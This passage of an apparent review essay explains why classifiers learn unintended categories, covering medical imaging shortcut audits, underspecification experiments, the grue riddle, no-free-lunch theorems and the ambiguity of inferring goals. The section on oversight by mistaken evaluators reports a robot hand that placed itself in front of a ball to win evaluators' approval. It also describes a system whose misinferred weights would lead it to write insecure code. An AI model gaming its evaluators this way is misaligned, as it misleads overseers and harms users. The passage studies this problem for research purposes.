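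The shoulders tended to be at the upper edge of the frame in positive pictures. Moving the shoulders in a negative picture to the top corners multiplied its predicted odds of being positive by about 700. These figures come from individual pictures, so they show that the networks responded to the markers and shoulders, but not how much those features contributed to overall accuracy.

### What each kind of audit can miss

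Testing a classifier at another hospital doesn't require guessing which feature is at fault, but it can miss a feature that both hospitals share. Chest drains, for example, accompany collapsed lungs almost everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a COVID-19 detector could use these clues and still pass an external test. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing AI on prostate biopsies, describes the same risk with scanners. If a particular scanner is associated with a particular diagnosis in both the training and the validation data, the validation result will be too optimistic. A lower score at a new hospital doesn't prove that the classifier uses the wrong feature either, because the patients may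 be harder to diagnose or the labels may follow a different standard.

Splitting results by subgroup helps identify the feature only if someone has recorded it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this method cannot detect failures caused by image properties missing from clinical records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories available to developers.

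Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering the pneumothorax images according to the network's internal representation of them. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, a difference that a person looking through the images would probably have noticed. The same procedure did not separate the relevant subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

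Editing a feature gives the strongest evidence that a model uses it, because the rest of the picture stays the same. But the auditor must already suspect that feature, and a crude edit may produce a picture unlike any real X-ray. The COVID-19 experiment used random patches to control for the second problem. *RoentMod*, published in March 2026, addresses the same problem by using a generative model to edit chest X-rays.

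Researchers can also check a data set for shortcuts without testing a particular classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used "detective" networks, each built to pick up one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive pictures from the negative ones, its property is available as a shortcut. The paper reports both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can rule out only those shortcuts for which someone has built a detective.

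### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites tests across four large chest X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of collection. The researchers who ran those tests blamed the data more than the network design. Drains also remain a standard test case, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a laboratory version with 1,152 X-rays in which drain and disease always went together.

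General-purpose models that handle both images and text can make a similar mistake. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These show that a doctor already suspected an illness. This case is less clear than the drain, because a pacemaker might itself count as "abnormal".

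In cancer research, the unintended feature can itself be biological. Some models estimate from a tissue image whether a tumour has a given biomarker, a molecular trait that helps doctors choose a treatment. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues showed that biomarkers often occur together or accompany visible traits of the tumour, so a model trained to detect one biomarker can learn signs of another. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four kinds of cancer, according to CLP Magazine. The models' accuracy varied substantially with the status of related biomarkers, and it dropped when the researchers looked only at certain tumours, such as high-grade breast cancers. The researchers warned in a University of Warwick press release that the models should not yet replace molecular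 testing.

Audits are harder for two further reasons. First, networks can use cues that people cannot see, as the studies reviewed in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) show. A radiologist who looks through a model's mistakes may therefore find nothing odd about them. Second, developers increasingly build many classifiers on one large pretrained model, and *SHORTKIT-ML* (April 2026) warns that a shortcut in the shared model can spread to all of them.

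### One training procedure, many models

Some of these failures are probably structural, like the one in the news collections, because the unintended feature adds information about the label. A chest drain helps a model identify a collapsed lung when the lung's edge is faint, and knowing the hospital helps it predict pneumonia when rates differ between hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues expect every well-trained model to share a structural failure, whereas models trained in the same way can turn out differently when the data is underspecified.

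D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early counts equally well. But with the first pair, the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the epidemic, and with the second, less than 5%. When they fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the search began.

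They looked for the same effect in larger models by repeating the training many times with different random seeds. They then gave each group of models an ordinary held-out test and a stress test, which is designed to check for one particular behaviour.

| Task | Models | Held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
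| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation between the model's gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in them: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | The same measure of gender associations: 0.3 to 0.7 |

The pixelated test used altered versions of the ordinary test's 50,000 photographs. With that many pictures, chance errors would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so the models must have differed in how they processed the pixelated images. In the pronoun task, the grammar of the test sentences was enough to identify the right person without any assumption about gender. In the similarity task, a model free of such assumptions would rate "a doctor is walking" as equally close to "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". In both tasks, some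 models relied on gender much more than others, and accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of which ones did.

The team also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease. The networks differed more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test. Ten networks for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Only one skin type showed more variation in accuracy between networks than chance would explain, and the team called that result exploratory.

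The team also trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 US veterans. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who worry them, often at unusual hours, so the time of a test is a clue to the patient's condition. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed the unrelated blood tests, the models did worse, some much more so than others. A model trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary test data. So at least two rules fitted the records equally well, one that used the time of day and one that did not.

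These experiments are direct evidence that the consistent set contained more than one rule. Models in a group had the same training data, and in most groups only the random seed differed. If the labels had allowed only one rule, every run would have learned it, and the models would have made the same mistakes on the stress tests. The models' held-out scores did differ slightly, but those scores usually had little relation to the stress-test results, so small differences in skill probably don't explain why the mistakes differed.

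Even if fifty runs all behave the same way, many other rules may still fit the labels, because a strong inductive bias can lead every run to the same rule. Changing only the seed explores a small part of the set of rules that fit, so D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a conservative check.

### How often it happens

Researchers choose what to audit and are more likely to publish a striking failure than a check that finds nothing wrong, so the published cases can't show how common these failures are. The three best-known medical audits also overlap because all used the NIH collection. The drain pattern has since been found in CheXpert, a separate collection, so it isn't peculiar to the NIH data.

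The closest available estimate of a base rate comes from reviews that compare each model's score on its own hospital's data with its score elsewhere. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, could make this comparison for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, but results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reported that more than 80% of the 86 algorithms in a Johns Hopkins review did worse on outside data. The decline was substantial for 24% of the algorithms, meaning more than 10% according to *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*.

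On these figures, models often lose a moderate amount of performance on outside data but rarely collapse, which fits Branwen's view that the tank story exaggerates the problem. Some lose nothing, such as a model described in *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* that detects a lung-cancer mutation from tissue images, with an AUC of 0.847 on its own data and 0.870 at other centres. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, a review of classifiers, lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on outside data and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

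The share of models that lose accuracy at a new hospital doesn't measure how many have learned an unintended category. A model may lose accuracy because the new scanner produces worse pictures, and one that detects drains rather than pneumothorax may lose none if the new hospital also uses drains. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (July 2026) reports that a commercial product did particularly well at detecting pneumothorax at several centres in two countries. However, a high overall score for pneumothorax doesn't rule out reliance on drains, as the NIH case showed.

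The reviews also cover only models that someone tested on data from elsewhere. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a 2026 review, found such tests in only 9 of 29 studies. Models in those nine detected 90% of lupus cases on average, compared with 92% in the studies that tested only on their own data. However, the 95% prediction interval for the detection rate in a new external test ran from 32% to 99%.

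## Proofs about what labels leave undetermined

An audit covers one classifier or dataset at a time, but philosophers and mathematicians have asked what is true of every dataset, whatever program learns from it. Their best-known puzzle is about the colour of emeralds, and some of the more recent results are about machines that infer what people want.

### Grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" for what he called the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it relative to a future time t, such as the start of 2040. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t.

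Call an object grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Each is then also grue, so a gem expert's records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. The two hypotheses disagree about an emerald first dug up in 2041, which should be blue if all emeralds are grue. Neither hypothesis requires a stone to change colour. Only emeralds that nobody examines before 2040 can distinguish the hypotheses, so the expert cannot get such an example until then.

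The vocabulary of "green" and "blue" and the vocabulary of "grue" and "bleen" are exactly symmetrical, so the form of the words gives no reason to predict with one and not the other. Goodman introduced "bleen" to answer the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition contains a date. "Bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would contain the date.

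Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have based far more predictions on "green" than on "grue", and when two hypotheses have the same support, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. This describes how people choose, but it doesn't show that the emeralds of 2041 will be green. Entrenchment is also little help with the ambiguities that trouble designers. "Red" and "fruit" are both thoroughly entrenched, and when two conflicting hypotheses use equally entrenched words, neither overrides the other under Goodman's definitions.

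The philosopher W. V. Quine relied on natural kinds instead. He held that people expect the next emerald to be green because green things are more alike than grue things, and people are born with a sense of which things are alike. Quine wrote that this sense is presumably a product of natural selection, in so far as it leads to successful predictions (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Other philosophers hold that some properties belong to the structure of the world and that scientists will discover which ones. *Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024) discusses the circularity in that proposal. Scientists rely on induction, so they already need to know which properties to generalise from. Hatef thinks philosophical arguments for the reality of scientific kinds can break the circle, provided they don't also rest on induction.

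Quine's answer explains why two people agree about emeralds. A computer program did not evolve alongside them, so it has their sense of similarity only to the extent that its design or training data supplies it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goodman's puzzle involves two rules, but Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a result about all possible rules, a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many possible true rules for which the first makes fewer mistakes on inputs outside the training set as there are for which the second does. This holds even if one algorithm uses cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on examples held back from training, and the other chooses the method that does worst on them.

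Suppose, for example, that a learner describes objects by whether they are red, whether they are fruit and whether they are edible. That gives eight kinds of object, of which the designers have labelled five. Strawberries and bananas are "yes", while carrots, radishes and coal are "no". The three unlabelled kinds are inedible red fruit (holly berries), inedible fruit of another colour (nightshade berries) and inedible red things that are not fruit (fire engines). These three can be labelled in 2³ = 8 ways. The table compares a learner that has learned "fruit" with one that has learned "edible fruit". Both categories fit all five labels.

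| Holly berry | Nightshade berry | Fire engine | Correct answers from "fruit" | Correct answers from "edible fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 2 |
| no | no | no | 1 | 3 |

Each learner gets 12 correct answers over the eight rows, an average of 1.5 out of 3, which is the same as tossing a coin would average. Any other learner would also get 12. The correct label for the holly berry is "yes" in four rows and "no" in the other four, so any fixed answer is right four times. The same is true of the nightshade berry and the fire engine, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 correct answers. The calculation doesn't use the five known labels, so the average is still 1.5 over all 256 possible rules instead of the eight that still fit.

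Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, extend the count to more than two labels. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs seen, k^(n − m) rules fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly 1/k of these rules assign each possible label.

### Real tasks are not random

The average of 1.5 treats all eight completions as equally likely, and critics of the theorem have focused on that assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that training data is worthless as evidence under this assumption. Even if people had classified the sky as blue for a thousand years, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite an earlier critique that called this a "uniformly random universe,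 in which learning is impossible". We should expect all learners to do equally badly in such a universe.

Labels in real collections look nothing like random ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) gives a limit on how often a random string of bits can be compressed. The chance of saving k bits or more is at most 2 to the power (1 − k). For a list of a thousand coin tosses, the chance of compressing it by at least 21 bits is therefore below one in a million. A list of a thousand labels that follow the rule "fruit" is far more compressible, since anyone with the descriptions of the objects can reproduce it from that one word.

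Wolpert knew that some algorithms do better than others in practice, but he argued that an unequal weighting of the possible rules could just as well favour one algorithm as another, so anyone who uses an algorithm has to justify the weighting that suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert hasn't justified equal weights either. They keep a weaker claim that needs no weights. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. In the table, "fruit" gets nothing right if only the fire engine is a "yes", while a learner built to give those answers gets all three right.

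The weaker statement is enough for the problem of ambiguous data. Five labels left eight possible rules, and the learner can choose between them only by its inductive bias. The regularity of the real world is a good reason to dismiss the rule "strawberries, bananas and fire engines", but it gives no reason to prefer either "fruit" or "edible fruit", because both are ordinary categories.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when a learner tries to get the right bias from earlier tasks, because guessing the next task from past tasks is itself a learning problem. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed way of answering 19 possible inputs with one of 19 possible outputs. A creature survives a day only if it answers that day's input correctly. If every possible way of answering is equally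 common at the start, the creatures that have survived three different inputs do no better than chance on a fourth. Selection has removed every creature that was wrong about the inputs that came up, but the survivors' answers to the other inputs are still evenly spread.

The population could generalise if it had started out uneven. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution did start that way, because simple mechanisms turn up by chance more often than complicated ones. Practical learners also start out uneven, since they commonly favour simple rules. But what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the rules, as it did with green and grue. Choosing a language in which the favoured rules have short names can make any set of preferences look like a preference for simplicity.

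### What a learning guarantee covers

Learning theory does offer guarantees that hold for any true rule, provided that rule is among those the learner can choose, an assumption called realizability. In the simplest case, the learner chooses among N rules and sees m examples drawn independently from one source. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the source fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the probability that any such rule fits them all is below N(1 − ε)ᵐ. Three binary features allow 256 yes-or-no rules. After 1,000 examples, the probability that a rule with more than 1% error still fits is below 256 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.1%.

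The designers can be almost 99% sure that every rule that still fits the examples, including every unintended one, is right about at least 99% of further objects from the same source. This guarantee doesn't extend to other sources, because a rule's error is measured only on the kinds of object that appear in the original one. Suppose the examples come from a greengrocer's shop that never stocks poisonous berries. "Fruit" and "edible fruit" then both have an error of zero, and the guarantee holds for both. But if the designers meant "edible fruit" and the learner settled on "fruit", it will be wrong 40% of the time in a hedgerow where 40% of the objects are holly or nightshade berries.

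This is also why Wolpert's theorem does not contradict such guarantees. He showed that a low training error, a large training set and a restricted class of rules do not together ensure a low error on inputs outside the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that Wolpert measured error only on those unseen inputs, while most of learning theory also counts inputs the learner has already seen. A learner can therefore do very well by the usual measure, because it has already seen most of the inputs it meets, and still be guessing about the rest.

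Theorists like small classes of rules because a smaller N gives a tighter guarantee, but the calculation doesn't determine which small class to use. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers start again from 0 after 18. An unknown function leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. One candidate is f(x) = x. Another is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which agrees with the first at all three points because the extra term is zero there. At x = 0, however, the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first belongs to a class of 361 straight lines, and the second belongs to a class of 361 cubics if its two leading terms are fixed in advance. A learner restricted to the wrong class would fit most larger samples badly, so more data would expose the mistake, but only if it included other values of x.

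Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no flaw in this. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a class of rules that someone has chosen, and come with a guarantee of good results relative to that class. This makes the inductive bias explicit, so people can argue about it. The designers remain responsible for choosing the class and for noticing when it contains two reasonable rules that the data cannot separate.

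### Many goals behind the same behaviour

People can convey what they want to a machine through their behaviour as well as through labels. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes how someone acts and infers a reward function, which assigns each situation a number based on how much the person wants to be in it. The machine can then plan its own actions to achieve a high total reward. The observed behaviour corresponds to the labels, and the reward function to the rule.

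Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given way of acting is the best possible. In the lecture notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition these functions must meet from the standard equations for optimal behaviour. In every situation, the person's action must lead, on average, to a next situation at least as valuable as any alternative action would. A situation's value includes the rewards the person can expect later. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that gives zero to everything, because every situation then has the same value.

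Suppose a woman always chooses a door that leads to an apple over a door that leads to a cake. If she chooses well, the apple is worth at least as much to her as the cake, but we can infer nothing else from her choices. The apple could be worth 1 or 10 and the cake 0. She could also dislike both, with the apple at −1 and the cake at −2. A third door to an empty room, worth 0, is a discriminating example because she will take it only if she dislikes apples.

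Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three sources of the ambiguity. A constant reward explains any behaviour, multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and two substantially different reward functions can both make the observed behaviour optimal. Rescaling is harmless, because a person who values the apple at 10 and the cake at 0 makes the same choices as one who values them at 1 and 0. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out more generally that a machine often doesn't need the exact reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in the task at hand.

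Ambiguity between substantially different reward functions does matter, and the usual remedy is to watch the person in more situations, as with the third door. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that this can resolve the ambiguity under a common model in which people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. The observer needs to see the person act on the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. Different kinds of evidence can also complement each other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out how much ambiguity remains with several kinds, including people's choices between two recorded sequences of behaviour.

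### Goals and mistakes

All these results assume that people pursue their goals well or fail only at random, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing what those mistakes are. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's reasoning and biases. Any pair for which p(R) = π counts as an explanation of the observed behaviour π. To set aside the difficulty of collecting data, they assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

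Their first theorem is that any reward function R can explain any behaviour π, because the planner p could ignore R and always produce π. The observer therefore learns nothing about R without some assumption about p. Without one, whatever a machine does, there is a reward function for which its regret (the reward it forgoes compared with the best course of action) is at least half of the largest regret possible.

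Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual way around no-free-lunch results, fails here. For example, most people would say that a man who loses money at a casino every evening wants money and overrates his chances of winning. The table lists that explanation and four others that predict exactly the same behaviour.

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses | What a machine serving that goal would do |
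|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Money | He overrates his chances | Help him to stop betting |
| Indifferent | Nothing | He would act this way whatever he wanted | Anything at all |
| Greedy | To do exactly what he does | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Help him to go on betting |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid everything he does | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Prevent him from doing what he does |
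| Negated | To be poor | He plans as if he wanted the opposite | Lose his money for him |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. They compare explanations by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function gives the behaviour π, so a few extra instructions turn a program for any explanation into a program for π. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π. A few extra instructions also turn a program for π into a degenerate explanation. In the greedy one, the reward is 1 for whatever action π prescribes and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward. The degenerate explanations are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible explanation in length.

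The ordinary explanation is probably much longer. It has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies, for example why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so choosing one explanation takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. They give reasons for the claim about length but offer it as a conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, which is missing. The argument also assumes a programming language in which the basic steps are short. One could design a language in which the ordinary explanation is the single symbol "0", but the designer would already have to know that explanation.

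Showing that the negated explanation is nearly as simple as the ordinary one requires no conjecture, because reversing the signs of the goal and the planner takes only a few instructions. Whether an observer can distinguish the two depends on how strongly the observer prefers simplicity. Under a common scheme, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's weight, so if the reversal adds ten bits, the ordinary explanation outweighs the negated one by 1,024 to 1. An observer using this scheme could get the sign right, but would still prefer a degenerate explanation to both if the conjecture holds.

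Asking the man what he wants doesn't get around the theorem either. If he says he wishes he could stop, his words are just more behaviour, and the greedy explanation accounts for them by assuming he is rewarded for saying exactly that. His answer helps only an observer who assumes that people are usually sincere and know something about their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share such assumptions in addition to a preference for simplicity. Designers can give these assumptions to a machine, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few would be enough.

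The theorem also applies to labels, since labelling is a kind of behaviour. Annotators who mark tomatoes "not fruit" may be applying the botanical category incorrectly or the cook's category correctly.

### Ratings from a mistaken evaluator

A less pessimistic result is possible if the designers know something about the evaluators' mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers people who rate an AI system's behaviour but may misunderstand it. It mentions an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, watching on video, approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that treats this approval as correct learns to put its hand there, but one that has information about what the evaluators believed can infer that they like grasping.

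In their model, the evaluator cares about a fixed list of features and gives each a weight. The true value of a piece of work is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The rating is the same sum, calculated from the features the evaluator believes are there. One of their examples is computer code with four features. The table uses their feature values, but its ratings come from weights chosen here for illustration: −10 for a security vulnerability, −3 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 2 for validity.

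| Code | Vulnerability, as believed | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Program D contains a vulnerability (the feature's true value is 1), but the evaluator misses it. Given the evaluator's beliefs, the system can work out the weights for syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but the weight for vulnerabilities could be any number because she never believed she saw one. A weight of +10 would produce the same four ratings as −10, and a system that adopted it would deliberately write insecure code.

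A system that assumes the evaluator sees everything does no better. It solves the same four equations with a 1 for D's vulnerability and gets a single answer, which wrongly gives vulnerabilities a weight of 0. Nothing in the result shows that the weight is undetermined. A system that models the evaluator's beliefs can detect this, and one more example can settle the weight. If the evaluator also rates a valid program E with a vulnerability she notices, she gives it −8. Since validity is worth 2, the system can infer that the vulnerability is worth −10, even though the evaluator is still wrong about D.

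Lang and Forré's general formula for what remains ambiguous is Λ(ker(E) ∩ V). V is the set of weightings the designers consider possible in advance, and E converts weights into ratings. The kernel of E, ker(E), contains every change to the weights that leaves all the ratings unchanged, such as raising the weight for vulnerabilities in the table. Λ converts those changes into changes in the true value of what the system might do. If the result is always zero, the ratings determine everything that matters, and Lang and Forré call the model complete. The model is certain to be complete if adding and subtracting multiples of the evaluator's beliefs can produce the true features of every possible piece of work.

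Prior knowledge can replace missing ratings by shrinking V. In another of their examples, a system writes stories for a child who cares about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Four suitable ratings determine the weight the child gives to each. Three are enough if the designers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

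All of this requires the designers to know which features the evaluator cares about and what she believes about each thing she rates. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that they cannot learn this from the ratings alone. Lang and Forré therefore allow the designers to use a richer model, provided it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows. If the richer model is also complete, it gives the right answer. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large pretrained model, because those features may include the concepts people use. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. The richer model's ambiguity is also at least as large as the correct model's, so removing it may take more ratings.

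## Why learners prefer simple rules, and when the simple rule is the wrong one

The most common inductive bias is a preference for simple rules. Some learning methods use an explicit formula for this preference. Neural networks have no such formula, but training usually leads them to simple rules. This preference is a large part of why machine learning works, but it also produces unintended categories when the intended one has a longer description or is slower to learn than another that fits the same examples.

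### Half the weight for each extra bit

In the explicit form, a rule that takes k bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−k) before the learner sees any data. This is the chance of producing the rule's description by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit description comes up about once in a thousand tries, and every further bit halves its chances. When labels arrive, the learner multiplies each rule's weight by the probability of those labels under that rule.

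In one version of the tank story, the tanks were photographed in the sun. Suppose the rule "bright picture" takes 10 bits to describe and "contains a tank" takes 30. If the learner halves a rule's weight for each extra bit, it starts with odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of brightness. The researchers then show it 100 sunny photographs with tanks and 100 dull ones without. Both rules predict every label correctly, so the learner multiplies both weights by the same number and the odds stay the same. Ten thousand more photographs of the same two kinds would not change them either.

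A photograph of a tank under cloud helps distinguish the tank rule from the brightness rule. If the labels contain no mistakes, one such photograph labelled "tank" rules out the brightness rule. If 1% of labels are wrong, the brightness rule remains possible, since the label might be a mistake. The label "tank" then has a probability of 99% under the tank rule and 1% under the brightness rule, so each such photograph multiplies the odds in favour of the tank rule by 99.

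| Cloudy tank photographs seen | Odds if no labels are wrong | Odds if 1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 for brightness | 1,048,576 to 1 for brightness |
| 1 | Brightness ruled out | 10,592 to 1 for brightness |
| 2 | Brightness ruled out | 107 to 1 for brightness |
| 3 | Brightness ruled out | 1.08 to 1 for brightness |
| 4 | Brightness ruled out | 92 to 1 for "tank" |

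Each photograph that distinguishes the two rules provides about 6.6 bits of evidence for the longer one. Four such photographs outweigh a million-to-one preference for the simpler rule, which is about 20 bits, and ten are enough even when the longer rule is 60 bits longer. A learner with a strong simplicity bias is therefore easy to correct, as long as somebody thinks to take these photographs.

There is good reason to trust a short rule that fits many labels, because a short rule almost never fits a long list of random ones. The fit almost certainly reflects a real regularity, but that regularity may not be the one the designers had in mind. In the tank example, brightness matches the labels because of the days on which the researchers took their photographs.

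### Why neural networks end up with simple rules

Training a neural network starts from random parameters, the network's internal numbers, and adjusts them to reduce the error. Nobody specifies how much to favor each rule, but training tends to produce simple ones. Researchers have given two main explanations. One is that more of the possible parameter settings produce simple rules, and the other is that training reaches simple rules sooner.

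Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a very small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. These allow 2⁷ = 128 input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The researchers set the network's parameters at random up to ten billion times and recorded which rule each setting produced. Some rules came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all rules were equally likely. A formula fitted to their counts gives the most common rule a probability of about 1 in 89 and the rarest a probability about 10³⁹ times smaller. The factor of 10³⁹ is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws are too few to produce the rarest rules. The frequent rules were all simple, meaning that the list of each rule's 128 answers compresses well.

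In the theory behind the experiment, the probability that a random network produces a rule of complexity K is at most 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the network. This bound has the same form as the explicit prior. If many parameter settings fit the training labels, and training picks among them roughly at random, it will usually find a simple rule. Valle Pérez and colleagues needed this assumption of roughly random selection to extend their result from random networks to trained ones. *Neural Redshift* (2024) also examined networks with random parameters, to separate the effect of a network's design from that of training, and found a bias towards simple functions before any training.

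Evidence about how quickly networks learn simple rules comes from observing them during training. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared image networks with linear classifiers, which only multiply each pixel by a fixed number, add up the results and check the total against a threshold. One task was to tell five classes of photograph from five others in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. When the network became as accurate as a linear classifier, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the information that the network's answers gave about the labels. A control classifier that was equally accurate but made its mistakes at random accounted for 31%. The 80% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the linear classifier that best matched the network. The network later learned more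 complicated distinctions, but it kept what it had learned early on, even when training continued until it fitted every label.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, saw the same order when they trained a network to reproduce a curve made of ten waves. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones were up to ten times as tall. When they randomly nudged a trained network's parameters, the high-frequency waves deteriorated most. This links learning speed to volume in parameter space, since a rule that survives only small nudges occupies a small region of that space. For shallow, very wide networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes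 about a hundred times as long to learn. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, also measured the preference for low frequencies in modern image classifiers.

How quickly a network learns a rule matters when the data is ambiguous, because training stops correcting the network once its error is close to zero. If the network quickly learns a rule that fits all the labels, it may never learn another that fits them equally well but takes longer to learn.

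The same bias can also pick out the right rule from a huge number of wrong ones. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks to label strings of 16 bits. The label depended on whether eight of the positions held an odd number of 1s, and the networks had to discover which eight. After training on 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings, the networks labelled new strings perfectly, although memorising the examples would have fitted the training labels just as well. More than 2 to the power 57,000 rules agree with those labels and differ on other strings.

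### Digits above vehicles

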